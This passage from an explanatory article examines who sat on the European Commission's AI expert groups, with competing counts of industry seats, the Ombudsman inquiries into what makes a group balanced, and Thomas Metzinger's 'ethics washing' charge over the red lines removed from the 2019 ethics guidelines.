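# Who sat on the European Commission's AI expert groups, and the charge of industry capture

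## What a Commission expert group is, and what counts as a balanced one

The European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws and oversees their application, takes advice on artificial intelligence from outside experts. The 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, its best-known advisers, wrote the EU's AI ethics guidelines and its recommendations on AI policy and investment between 2018 and 2020. Since June 2026, a Scientific Panel and an Advisory Forum have advised the Commission on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. Critics have long accused the Commission of giving companies too many seats on such bodies. Some go further and allege industry capture, meaning that businesses steer public advice or rules in their own favour.

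Campaigners were writing open letters to the Commission about its advisers in 2008, before any of these AI bodies existed. Years of complaints followed, and they led to the rules under which officials later chose the AI experts. Those officials had to aim for a "balanced" group but had been given no definition of the word.

### How the groups work

An expert group is a consultative body that the Commission or one of its departments sets up for advice and expects to meet more than once. This definition comes from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules* (2016), or C(2016)3301, the rulebook for all such groups. Members help to prepare new laws and policies, comment on the detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers delegated to it, and advise on how to apply existing laws. They have no power to make decisions. Officials stressed in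 the European Commission's *Reply by the Commission on a request for information* that they remain fully independent in how they assess the experts' advice.

The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman opens inquiry into how Commission applies transparency rules for expert groups* (2024) put the number of expert groups at nearly 1,100, including sub-groups. The European Commission counted about 660 groups and 460 sub-groups. Many groups consist only of national officials, and the charge of industry capture concerns the others.

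Since 2016 a department that wants outside members must normally publish a call for applications and leave it open for at least four weeks. The Commission can skip the call in urgent cases or for "overriding priorities", but must then publish objective criteria for its choice. Officials choose from the applicants and must aim, "as far as possible", for a high level of expertise, geographical balance and a balanced representation of know-how and interests. They may take into account how many people responded.

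The rulebook has five types of member:

| Type | Who sits | On whose behalf |
|---|---|---|
| A | Individuals in a personal capacity | Their own; they must act independently and in the public interest |
| B | Individuals who represent an interest common to several stakeholders | That shared interest, never a single company or organisation |
| C | Organisations, such as companies, NGOs, trade unions, universities and law firms | The organisation |
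| D | National, regional or local authorities of EU member states | The authority |
| E | Other public bodies, such as EU agencies and international organisations | The body |

Only Type A members must act independently. A Type C member from a car maker, for example, may argue for car makers' interests. Members of types B and C must instead join the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of those who try to influence its decisions, so that outsiders can see whom they represent.

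Applicants for Type A seats must declare their interests. Officials, usually from the unit that runs the group, then judge whether those interests could compromise the applicant's independence, or reasonably appear to. If so, they may reject the applicant, exclude them from certain discussions, or offer them a Type B seat. The same company engineer might therefore sit as an independent expert or as an industry representative, depending on the officials' judgment.

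In its 2018 *Call for applications for the selection of members* of the High-Level Group, the European Commission's digital department invited applications for types A, B and C, for a group of up to 30 members. The call asked for competence in AI or in related fields, which ranged from law and ethics to neuroscience and labour economics. It repeated the promise of balance "as far as possible" but did not set a number of seats for companies, academics or civil society.

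### ALTER-EU's complaint

In July 2010, the Alliance for Lobbying Transparency and Ethics Regulation (ALTER-EU) complained about the matter to the European Ombudsman. ALTER-EU has nearly 200 members, including campaign groups, trade unions, academics and public affairs firms. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration, its term for poor or improper conduct by an EU institution. It can propose remedies but cannot impose them, and it cannot rule on the merits of EU legislation.

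Access Info Europe's *Commission urged to tackle dominance of business in expert groups* summarises the complaint as four allegations. The European Ombudsman's decision closing the case in December 2013 listed five, because it split the point about unpublished information in two.

ALTER-EU mainly alleged that business held a majority among the non-government members of many groups, and its complaint covered 111 of them. The Commission called the allegation "largely groundless or inaccurate". It argued that a group's task determines who should sit on it, that a civil society majority might not suit a technical group, and that anyone without a seat could still give their views in public consultations and hearings. ALTER-EU proposed that no single type of interest, big business in particular, should supply more than half of the non-government members.

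The European Ombudsman rejected that limit, reasoning that expert groups do not settle policy by vote, so judging their balance is "not simply an exercise in arithmetic". But the Ombudsman also named groups that were hard to defend under any notion of balance, such as the Euro Cash User Group, where 24 of 27 members were corporate. Even the count can be disputed. CARS 2020, a group on the car industry, had 16 seats, excluding public bodies. The Ombudsman counted eight for industry and eight for trade unions, NGOs and consumer associations, while ALTER-EU counted ten as corporate. The Ombudsman recorded both figures but did not reconcile them.

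ALTER-EU also objected to industry staff sitting "in a personal capacity". It argued that employees cannot set aside their employer's interests, even if they sign a promise to serve the public. The Commission answered that some tasks require industry knowledge and that it screened candidates for conflicts of interest. The Ombudsman shared the doubts about signed promises but would not support a ban, reasoning that if working for an interested organisation were enough to make someone its representative, hardly anyone could sit in a personal capacity, because there is no agreed test for whether an organisation acts purely in the public interest.

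The Commission itself provided the best evidence for ALTER-EU on this point. The European Parliament had held back €2 million of the 2012 budget for expert groups, and one of its conditions for releasing the money was that lobbyists and executives no longer sit in a personal capacity. The Commission then reviewed its lists and found that in 31 groups, some or all of the supposedly independent experts represented stakeholders or, in some cases, governments.

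ALTER-EU wanted general rules on selection criteria, with a safeguard against corporate domination. The Commission replied that needs differ too much from group to group for such rules, and the Ombudsman found this convincing.

It largely won on the issue of unpublished membership lists and minutes. The Commission maintained that its public register of groups was complete, but in early 2012 the register's search page still carried a notice warning users that it was not. An advisory group on energy policy up to 2050 was missing from the register, and some published minutes gave only a rough outline of what members had discussed.

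In June 2013 the European Ombudsman offered the Commission a "friendly solution", or settlement. It suggested that the Commission clarify when its consultation standards applied to expert groups, define its categories of members, complete the register and add fuller minutes, make the register easier to use, and take further measures towards balance. ALTER-EU's *Ombudsman recommends Commission does more to tackle dominance of business interests* (2013) announced that the investigation had found "numerous cases of maladministration". The Ombudsman's own wording was more guarded, stating that the gaps in the register "suggested an instance of maladministration" and that the thin minutes "could amount to" one. On balance the Ombudsman approved of the rules but criticised how the Commission applied them.

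The case closed that December. By then the Commission had committed to rebalancing more than fifty groups. The Ombudsman treated every part of the settlement as accepted except the one on categories, which the Ombudsman dropped. ALTER-EU protested that corporate representatives held 52% of the seats in groups created over the past year. The Ombudsman declined to extend the 2010 complaint to those groups and promised a new inquiry instead.

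### The request for a definition

Emily O'Reilly, then Ombudsman, opened that inquiry, OI/6/2014/NF, in May 2014. In *EU Ombudsman puts Commission's corporate-dominated Expert Groups back under the spotlight* (2014), Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, accused the Commission of "standing still – or even moving backwards". After a public consultation, the European Ombudsman (2015) asked for legally binding rules, including a definition of balanced representation.

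The European Commission refused in May 2015. It argued that business is not one bloc, because companies in different sectors often want different things. It also said that civil society organisations do not always answer calls for applications and sometimes turn down direct invitations, so it could not promise a mix of members that it might be unable to achieve. It saw no "real added value" in a new decision because the commissioners had already adopted the existing rules together. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Commission claims its house order rejects key ombudsman recommendations* (2015) objected that Parliament and the public would have to take the Commission's word for it.

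The argument about rival companies is weaker than it looks because, as ALTER-EU had already replied in the earlier case, competitors may disagree about a great deal and still leave out the public interest, which is not the sum of commercial interests. The shortage of applicants was a real difficulty. In her recommendation of January 2016, the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, agreed that business will almost always have more resources for this work than civil society. But she concluded that the Commission should make balance a requirement and allow justified exceptions. Before using an exception, she said, it should consider a smaller group or a different mandate, and in some cases there might be no point in setting up the group at all.

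By then O'Reilly had also moved closer to the Commission's view that a group is "balanced" if its members together have the types of expertise its mandate requires. She asked only that the Commission write a similar definition into its rules. She made this request as a "suggestion", because the Ombudsman reserves the stronger "recommendation" for cases of maladministration. She found maladministration only in the secrecy of the groups' work, and recommended that minutes set out members' positions and that deliberations be open to scrutiny by default.

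The Commission adopted its new rules, the first to be legally binding, on 30 May 2016. Public calls became the norm, Type A members had to publish their declarations of interests, and minutes had to be "meaningful and complete". Outvoted members gained the right to attach their reasons to a group's report. Public authorities could send only civil servants or other public employees, so they could not give their seats to company staff.

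The Commission still did not define balance, kept the words "as far as possible", and declined to set criteria for telling economic from non-economic interests. It told O'Reilly that caps or quotas would often produce "an artificial composition of groups" that could not supply the advice it needed. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The Commission's new rules on Expert Groups* (2016) credited the reform with two positive changes but criticised it for leaving big business "unchallenged".

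O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, was kinder in the decision that closed the inquiry in November 2017, calling the result "commendable" but regretting the missing definition. O'Reilly had suggested that the Commission describe, for each group, the composition it wanted and why. The Commission answered that a definition of balance for every group was "neither appropriate nor useful". O'Reilly nonetheless marked the suggestion "fully implemented", reasoning that clear mandates and detailed calls came close enough. That verdict is hard to follow. The call for the High-Level Group, published a few months later, listed relevant fields and kinds of organisation but did not indicate how many company members would be too few or too many.

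### The inquiry of 2024

O'Reilly returned to the subject on 1 July 2024 with inquiry OI/3/2024/KR. In *How the European Commission applies its revised rules of 2016*, O'Reilly (2024) told the Commission's president that civil society groups and academics had raised concerns about how the Commission applied the 2016 rules. The questions that followed were about openness: the quality of minutes, the streaming of meetings, and documents scattered over several websites.

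The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission applies the rules governing expert groups* closed the inquiry on 21 February 2025, finding that "no further inquiries are justified" at that stage, given what the Commission had supplied. O'Reilly credited the Commission for its internal guidelines, staff training and a network of coordinators who check that departments follow the rules. O'Reilly also suggested that the Commission publish its guidelines, list in the minutes any documents it withholds, set deadlines for publication, and improve the search functions of its registers.

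A tougher reading was possible, because the Commission could point to only 178 public or streamed meetings since December 2017, across more than a thousand groups and sub-groups over about seven years. O'Reilly did not examine whether any group was balanced, so the outcome is not evidence either way about industry's share of the seats.

### Three tests of balance

These exchanges involved three different ideas of a balanced group. The first is that each interest has an equal number of seats. O'Reilly noted that the word "balanced" literally suggests this, but she set it aside. The second, which was ALTER-EU's test, is that no single interest may hold a majority. The third is that the members together know what the task requires. O'Reilly settled on the third, though she was willing to consider the ratio of economic to non-economic interests where a group's mandate made it relevant.

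A hypothetical group of 20 advises on AI for reading hospital scans. It has four civil servants, nine people from companies, three academics, two people from patients' organisations and two from trade unions. Between them, they understand machine learning, radiology, patient safety and the law on medical devices. The group passes the test of covering the relevant expertise but fails the test of equal seats. It also fails ALTER-EU's test, because companies hold nine of the 16 non-government seats, or 56%. If the civil servants are counted too, the companies' share drops to 45%, which is not a majority.

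If each of the five categories had four seats, they would be equally represented and no interest would have a majority, but the group could not do its job if none of its 20 members had ever read a scan.

Coverage also has a weakness, because the Commission writes the mandate against which it judges the group. ALTER-EU had met this problem with an advisory group on the competitiveness of biotechnology. If competitiveness is the whole task, company experts alone may cover it well. ALTER-EU objected that nobody should study the competitiveness of biotechnology without looking at its ethics and safety.

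The result of the majority test depends on how members are labelled. If academics replace two of the nine company members in the hospital group, companies hold seven of the 16 non-government seats and the group passes. But if those two academics run laboratories that the same companies pay for, a critic will still count nine company seats.

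## Who sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, and who counts as industry

The Commission's digital department took applications for the High-Level Group from 9 March to 9 April 2018, according to EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a copy of the group's register entry. Members would get travel costs but no fee, and sitting parliamentarians could not apply. The department had planned for up to 30 members, with a reserve list of up to 30 more to replace anyone who left. On 14 June it appointed 52 from nearly 500 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making and held one of the seats, counted 30 men and 22 women.

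Under the terms of the call, the department also appointed the chair, on the group's recommendation. The chair was Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a Finnish businessman who had been president of Nokia until 2005 (Zara 2024, *The role of experts in the decision-making process of the European Union*). Two researchers, Nozha Boujemaa and Barry O'Sullivan, were the vice-chairs.

The group published draft ethics guidelines on 18 December 2018, received comments from more than 500 people, and published the final text on 8 April 2019. It published 33 policy and investment recommendations on 26 June 2019. These dates come from *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* by Smuha (2019), who had coordinated the group at the Commission but wrote in her own name. The European Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year, partly so that outside organisations could try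 out the guidelines. The group finished in July 2020 with a self-assessment checklist for developers and a paper on applying the recommendations in the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing. Fraunhofer IAO, the research institute of one member, dates the checklist to 17 July.

### The members by post

The Commission's web page of July 2018, copied in *europa.eu AI* (2018), named all 52 members and described most of their posts. Sorted by those descriptions, they were:

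| Post in July 2018 | Members |
|---|---|
| A single company (15) | Jakob Uszkoreit (Google), Francesca Rossi (IBM), Markus Noga (SAP), Urs Bergmann (Zalando), and staff of AXA, Bayer, BMW, Bosch, Element AI, Nokia Bell Labs, Orange, Santander, Sigfox, STMicroelectronics and Telenor |
| A trade association (4) | Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl (DIGITALEUROPE), Iris Plöger (Federation of German Industries), Pierre Lucas (Orgalime), George Sharkov (European DIGITAL SME Alliance) |
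| A university, research institute or think tank (18) | Among them Luciano Floridi (Oxford), Thomas Metzinger (Mainz), Virginia Dignum (Delft), Mark Coeckelbergh (Vienna) and Andrea Renda (Centre for European Policy Studies) |
| A consumer, union, rights or disability group (5) | Ursula Pachl (BEUC, for consumers), Thiébaut Weber (ETUC, for trade unions), Fanny Hidvegi (Access Now, for digital rights), Lorena Jaume-Palasí (AlgorithmWatch), Klaus Höckner (an Austrian association for blind and visually impaired people) |
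| A public body (3) | Joanna Goodey (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights), Catelijne Muller (European Economic and Social Committee), Stefano Quintarelli (Agency for Digital Italy) |
| Hard to place (7) | Pekka Ala-Pietilä, Yann Bonnet, Loubna Bouarfa, Gry Hasselbalch, Robert Kroplewski, Françoise Soulié Fogelman, Jaan Tallinn |

By this count, companies and their associations held 19 of the 52 seats, or 37%. Every published count is higher, partly because the people in the last row can also be counted as business. Ala-Pietilä chaired three company boards. The Commission listed Bouarfa only as a "machine learning expert", but she worked at the company OKRA. Soulié Fogelman was a consultant in data mining and AI. Tallinn helped build Skype and, as VentureBeat reported, invested early in DeepMind, the AI company that Google later bought. If all four count as business, industry held 23 seats, or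 44%.

Some members also changed jobs or listed affiliations within months. By December 2018, Cristina San José had moved from Santander, a bank, to the European Banking Federation, a trade association. Quintarelli's affiliation had changed from Italy's digital agency to a firm called Garden Ventures. Bonnet, a former head of the French Digital Council's secretariat, was at ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

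### The competing counts

The journalists Klöver and Fanta put the number of experts from companies at 23 of 52 in *No red lines* (2019), or 26 with the lobby associations. AlgorithmWatch, which had left the group in October 2018, published the article in English. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gave business 26 of 56 members. The official figures come from Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, who told the European Parliament that the final group had 50 members, 23 of them from industry (*Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, 2022, in reply to question E-004975/2021).

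| | Klöver and Fanta | EUobserver | Breton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members counted | 52 | 56 | 50 |
| Industry | 23 (44%), or 26 with lobby associations (50%) | 26 (46%) | 23 (46%) |
| Academia | No total given | 21 (38%) | 17 (34%) |
| Civil society | 10 (19%) | 6 (11%) | 6 (12%) |
| Public bodies | No total given | 3 (5%) | 4 (8%) |
| Industry's share without public bodies | 52%, with associations | 49% | 50% |

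The totals differ because the membership changed. Breton told Parliament that the Commission had replaced departing members from the reserve list, where possible with someone of a similar profile. By December 2018, Airbus and the consumer group ANEC had joined and AlgorithmWatch, BMW and Sigfox had left, which fits that description. EUobserver names both BMW and Airbus as members, so its 56 probably covers everyone who was ever a member, while Breton counted only those left at the end.

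The two figures of 23 probably count different things. Klöver and Fanta meant only companies. Breton had no separate category for trade associations, and since he listed only six places for civil society, he almost certainly counted them as industry. Klöver and Fanta's number is also hard to reproduce. The official list has 15 company employees, or 19 with the four business people from the last row, and the journalists did not print the names behind their 23.

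They counted ten civil society organisations, while Breton counted six. Their ten may well include public bodies such as the Agency for Fundamental Rights, since Breton's six civil society members and four public bodies also add up to ten. They counted only four ethics experts in the group, but the Commission's list gives five members a post with "ethics" in its description, and the group also included the philosophy professors Metzinger and Coeckelbergh.

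The last row of the table applies ALTER-EU's majority test, which leaves out public bodies. Klöver and Fanta gave no number for public bodies, so their 52% assumes the two that Palladino identified in *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*. The group narrowly fails the test on Klöver and Fanta's count, sits exactly at the limit on Breton's, and narrowly passes on EUobserver's, so reclassifying one consultant could change the result.

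Official member types do not separate industry from other members either. Palladino's study of the original 52 members found 19 people appointed in a personal capacity (Type A), one representative of a shared interest (Type B), 30 organisations (Type C) and two public bodies (Type E). Type C includes both Google and BEUC, and Type A includes both professors and the chair.

The gap between industry and civil society depends much less on how members are classified. Industry had nearly four seats for every civil society seat by Breton's own figures, and more than four by EUobserver's.

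### A chair on SAP's board

Ala-Pietilä also sat on the supervisory board of SAP, the German software company. The Commission published this next to his name, but he was a Type A member, as Zara notes, and so was supposed to be independent.

SAP employee Markus Noga was a member of the group, Ala-Pietilä sat on SAP's board, and SAP belonged to DIGITALEUROPE, whose director general was also a member. BEUC's Pachl complained to Klöver and Fanta that SAP was in effect represented three times. That overstates DIGITALEUROPE's part, since the association represents dozens of large companies, and Ala-Pietilä's board seat does not prove that he took SAP's side. But the Commission's rules also cover the appearance of a conflict, which a seat on the board of a company that sells AI could easily create. Counting Ala-Pietilä as a neutral expert because he held a Type A seat means relying on the Commission's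 judgment of him.

### Academics with technology money

EUobserver found at least nine academics and civil society representatives whose institutions had financial links to Big Tech, often worth millions of euros. It named the technical universities of Munich, Vienna and Delft, the French institute Inria, and two German research organisations, Fraunhofer and DFKI. If all nine counted as industry, industry's share would rise to 35 of the 56 seats in EUobserver's count, or 63%.

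EUobserver did not calculate that total, and it would be a poor measure. A grant to a large university may never reach the professor who sits on an expert group. TU Vienna is on the list, yet its professor Sabine Köszegi told the same reporters that what Google does in practice "is not okay". Access Now also takes money from technology companies, but its analyst Daniel Leufer said it had criticised industry's dominance of the group and pushed for regulation.

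Two members had closer ties to industry. Google and Microsoft funded the Digital Ethics Lab that Luciano Floridi ran at Oxford. While serving on the group, Floridi also declared direct funding from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles, the subject the Commission had asked the group to write about. In 2019 he joined Google's advisory council on responsible AI, which the company cancelled about a week after announcing it. Floridi told EUobserver that he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders".

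Andrea Renda held the Google Chair of Digital Innovation at the College of Europe, a graduate school for EU studies, from 2017 to 2020. He was also a senior research fellow at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank whose corporate members included Google, Facebook and Microsoft, each paying €15,000 a year. All three took part in an AI task force he chaired there. Renda replied that neither post had interfered with his work as an independent member. He said Google had no role in choosing him for the chair and had never meddled in his work.

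Both men denied that the money influenced them, and EUobserver produced no evidence that it had. Neither addressed how the funding might look to an outsider. Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared Big Tech's lobbying with the tobacco industry's, said the money can have an effect without changing anyone's mind, because critics of the companies are less likely to apply for posts that the companies pay for. A government that recruits its advisers from the holders of such posts will hear too much from one side, even if every adviser is honest.

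In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a Corporate Europe Observatory report on lobbying over the AI Act, Schyns (2023) criticised the Commission's "widespread reliance" on academics with Big Tech funding and argued that such funding creates conflicts of interest across the field. The report also counts nine members with funding ties, but this appears to repeat EUobserver's finding rather than add a second one. Schyns also called Floridi's place on Google's council "entirely in line" with a leaked Google plan to use "academic allies" against regulation. The report does not show that Floridi acted on the plan, and without such evidence the criticism is guilt by association. The Commission did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for comment.

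### The declarations of interest

The Type A members' declarations of interest might have clarified some of this. EUobserver asked for them, but the Commission refused, saying they contained personal data. That refusal seems to conflict with the 2016 rules, which require the declarations to be published.

EUobserver added that it was unclear whether the Commission had checked for conflicts, but Breton had told Parliament three months earlier that the Commission had scrutinised the declarations to make sure that nobody serving in a personal capacity had a conflict of interest. He did not say how officials had treated a funded research post or a company directorship, or whether they had turned anyone down, and Parliament could not check his account without the declarations.

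By Palladino's tally, 33 of the 52 members held seats that required no declaration of interests, so publishing every declaration would still have left out most of the group. A university that joined as an organisation did not have to submit one, regardless of what its professor's laboratory received from Google.

### Did the group need so many companies?

Pachl told Klöver and Fanta that the group was "too industry-dominated" and did not reflect its mandate. Weber, of the trade union confederation ETUC, called the number of civil society members, six, "very, very low". According to EUobserver, ETUC had struggled to get a seat and got one only when one of its member unions gave one up. Weber also complained that nobody knew the selection criteria. This complaint is unfair, because the European Commission had set them out in the call, though without quotas. EUobserver also reported that internal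 documents showed plans for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones.

Breton defended the group's membership by saying that it had two jobs, the ethics guidelines and the investment recommendations, and that even the guidelines went well beyond ethics. It therefore needed people who understood research, business, law, data protection and the use of AI in practice. The Commission also wanted companies of several types and sizes from several sectors, which required a fair number of them. Smuha adds the practical reason that companies were among those who would have to apply the voluntary guidelines. Bonefeld-Dahl, in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), praised the guidelines as the work of "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group".

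The list supports Breton's point about sectors. It includes a bank, an insurer, a car maker, a drug company, a chip maker, a fashion retailer and several telecoms firms, and there is no reason to think they wanted the same things from EU policy. Schyns's report itself gives an example from the later fight over the AI Act, when the European DIGITAL SME Alliance advised small companies not to sign a letter that Big Tech was promoting.

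But the same reasoning would also have justified more seats for civil society. Workers, consumers and disabled people differ at least as much as banks and car makers do, and most of these interests had a single representative. The Commission could have made room, since it had already gone 22 seats over its planned maximum. It might have answered, as it did to the Ombudsman in 2015, that too few civil society organisations apply. Outsiders can't check this because the Commission's announcement did not break down the nearly 500 applications by type, but ETUC's trouble in getting a seat suggests that a shortage of applicants was not the only problem.

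The group also had a gap in expertise, the Commission's own preferred measure of balance. Pachl pointed out that it had no academic expert on data protection, although the call had listed that field by name and Breton later cited it as a reason for the group's breadth. Access Now works on privacy, so the subject had some representation, but the omission is strange for a group of 52 people writing about AI.

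How much the numbers mattered depends partly on how the group made decisions. It decided by consensus, with a simple majority vote as a fallback. By Klöver and Fanta's higher count, industry had 26 of the 52 members, one short of a majority. Smuha argues that consensus stopped any one set of stakeholders from imposing its views. She also notes that no member used the right to attach a dissenting opinion, and that members of the same stakeholder group were often on different sides of the most heated questions, such as whether to mention the risks of human-level AI.

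Palladino's research partly supports her. He collected statements on AI by 40 of the members, mostly from before the group began, and mapped the ideas they had in common. Companies, academics and campaigners largely shared a vocabulary of human-centred AI, transparency and fundamental rights. They disagreed about regulation, with business members warning against heavy-handed rules and civil society wanting new laws. Palladino thought the two sides were closer than in earlier debates about technology. He could not trace how they had bargained, because the Commission did not publish transcripts of the meetings.

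The balance of seats therefore mattered most on the question of binding law. Consensus protected the minority on that question, but it also let a determined bloc keep a passage out by withholding agreement. Metzinger accused the industry members of keeping out the red lines this way.

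## Metzinger's charge of "ethics washing", and how far it holds

Thomas Metzinger, a professor of theoretical philosophy at the University of Mainz, represented the European University Association, which speaks for about 800 universities, on the High-Level Group. When the Commission presented the ethics guidelines in April 2019, he attacked them in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an article in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud", though he also thought they were the best in the world on their subject. His main accusation was that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time" and to prevent or delay effective regulation. Haggstrom (2019) quoted and endorsed this accusation in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

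### What the guidelines ask for

The guidelines are voluntary. They call AI "trustworthy" if it is lawful, ethical and robust, and they start from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how a system works and why it reached a decision. From these the group derived seven requirements, which Smuha lists:

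- oversight by people, who stay free to make their own decisions
- reliable and secure operation
- respect for privacy and careful handling of data
- openness about how the system works
- fair treatment of everyone, without discrimination
- benefit to society and the environment
- clear responsibility for the results

A checklist then turns each requirement into questions for the people who build or use a system.

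Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", in a passage reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. Klöver and Fanta, who disliked the group's make-up as much as he did, thought the text "remarkably concrete". For example, it requires that people be able to get an explanation when an AI system has a decisive effect on their lives. Both descriptions are fair, because the guidelines go into detail about how to build AI systems but do not rule any out.

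Metzinger also called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He argued that only people can be trustworthy and that an untrustworthy company or government with robust AI will behave badly more effectively. Smuha replied that the final text applies the word "trustworthy" to the people and processes around a system as well as to the system itself. This answers the logical objection and also the one about bad governments, since a system must be lawful and ethical as well as robust to count as trustworthy.

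His suspicion that the phrase was a sales pitch is harder to dismiss, but he later saw marketing value in the idea himself. In "Geist aus der Flasche", a 2021 interview with the German higher education magazine *Forschung & Lehre*, he said that ethically trustworthy technology could be Europe's selling point against the United States and China.

### What "ethics washing" means

Metzinger made the term "ethics washing" famous but did not coin it. Wagner had already used it in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018). A footnote in that paper credits Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018, about two weeks before the Commission appointed the High-Level Group. *Digital ethicswashing* (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024), a review of the research, links the term's rise to Metzinger's 2019 criticisms.

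In slides for a European Parliament event on 19 March 2019, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. The charge is therefore about purpose. A company would be ethics washing if it paid for a long public debate about the ethics of facial recognition so that officials would put off a ban. A group is not ethics washing if it sincerely wants to prevent harm but writes feeble guidelines because its members cannot agree on anything stronger. A company that tells officials a ban on facial recognition would cost jobs is engaged in ordinary lobbying.

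Metzinger attacked a Munich research centre on AI ethics, founded with $7.5 million from Facebook, as an example of ethics washing. Its head, Christoph Lütge, replied in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) that whatever a company's motives, "what counts for ethics is the outcome". This view is convenient for someone who has accepted the money, and it ignores failed attempts to delay a law. But purposes are difficult to prove, and Lütge's view does suggest checking whether the guidelines delayed or weakened binding law.

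Schultz and colleagues define ethics washing more loosely, as creating an impression of ethical AI with no real ethical theory, argument or ethicists behind it. The guidelines do not fit that description, since several ethicists worked on them and Metzinger himself thought their grounding in European fundamental values "excellent".

### The argument

Put together from his article, slides and interviews, Metzinger's case runs as follows:

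1. Industry had great weight in the group.
2. It used that weight to remove the red lines.
3. The guidelines that remained bind nobody.
4. While people debate ethics, lawmakers wait.

The conclusion is that the guidelines help industry to hold off binding law.

The claim about industry's weight is sound, since companies and their associations were the largest bloc, though not a majority. Nobody disputes that the guidelines are non-binding. Smuha objected that the members were not to blame for this, because the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines. That is a sound defence of the members, but it leaves the Commission open to the charge of ethics washing. Metzinger had told Klöver and Fanta that politicians, too, sometimes cultivate ethics as a substitute for regulation. Wagner had raised the same problem while the guidelines were still being planned. He asked why the Commission, if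 it wanted to base them on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, did not simply call for those rights to apply to digital technology.

The group knew about this criticism. After commenters complained that the draft blurred law and ethics, the group set up a small legal task force to remove anything that suggested ethics washing. The final text states that companies must obey the law first and that it is not meant to replace or deter regulation. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) already had a similar disclaimer. Such a disclaimer is easy to write whatever the intention behind it, so it is weak evidence of what anyone intended.

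### How the red lines disappeared

According to Metzinger, he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando, were originally given the job of drawing up red lines. A company employee therefore helped to write the list. The two men held several workshops. Klöver and Fanta reported that they wanted to rule out, among other things, research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as practised in China, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

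EUobserver reported that after several meetings the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses of AI. Metzinger said industry representatives had given an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving."

Successive drafts confirm part of this story. The law firm Freshfields noted that a leaked early version listed "Red Lines for the application of AI", uses that "should not happen on EU-territory" (Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*). In the draft that the group published on 18 December 2018, the heading had become "Critical concerns raised by AI", and the group admitted that its members disagreed on how far these areas raised concerns. The red lines were therefore gone before the public consultation began.

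Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* shows that the final guidelines moved the concerns from the first chapter to the end of the last one, after some examples of AI's benefits. All four subjects still appeared there in some form, but as risks to consider.

The drafts do not show who forced the change. The account of the ultimatum rests on Metzinger's recollection, which EUobserver published more than three years after the event. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC supports him on the general point, having told Klöver and Fanta in 2019 that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DIGITALEUROPE had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment then and did not answer EUobserver later, and neither article has a reply from Ala-Pietilä. This is good evidence that industry pressed for the change, though the exact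 threat is thinly supported.

Industry lost some arguments. When Google's Jakob Uszkoreit proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the text, the other members refused. Some objections to the red lines also had no commercial motive. Metzinger recalled in Forschung & Lehre that some members preferred to leave the decision on autonomous weapons to national governments.

He also overstated the loss when he told Klöver and Fanta that the document had no non-negotiable ethical principles left. The final text describes some rights and principles, such as human dignity, as absolute, and says that if there is no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger acknowledges in his own slides that such situations can arise. The list of specific uses did disappear, and this was a serious loss because without it each company decides for itself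 whether its product violates those principles.

### The deleted passage on long-term risks

The December draft also had a passage on distant dangers: conscious AI, AI that makes its own moral judgments, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. According to the draft, these might be very unlikely, but the possible harm justified funding research into them. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, had worked with Metzinger on some text for the guidelines, but the group did not use it.

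The passage was reduced to a footnote saying that some members saw such risks while many others thought them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta reported that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed. They gave no source for this and printed no comment from either academic.

Smuha recalled that members argued about long-term risks until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that such risks mattered, but even members of the same stakeholder group disagreed on whether they included general AI and artificial moral agents.

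This episode weakens Metzinger's explanation of what went wrong. Floridi had funding from Google, but nothing shows that it lay behind the threat, and Dignum reportedly made the same one. Because the group worked by consensus, any member whose departure would embarrass it, whether from a university or a company, could get a passage removed by threatening to leave, though industry had more such members than anyone else.

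Metzinger's worry has held up. In November 2025, the announcement of a lecture at TU Wien cited warnings from leading AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that developers cannot fully predict or control some advanced systems.

### Did the debate delay a law?

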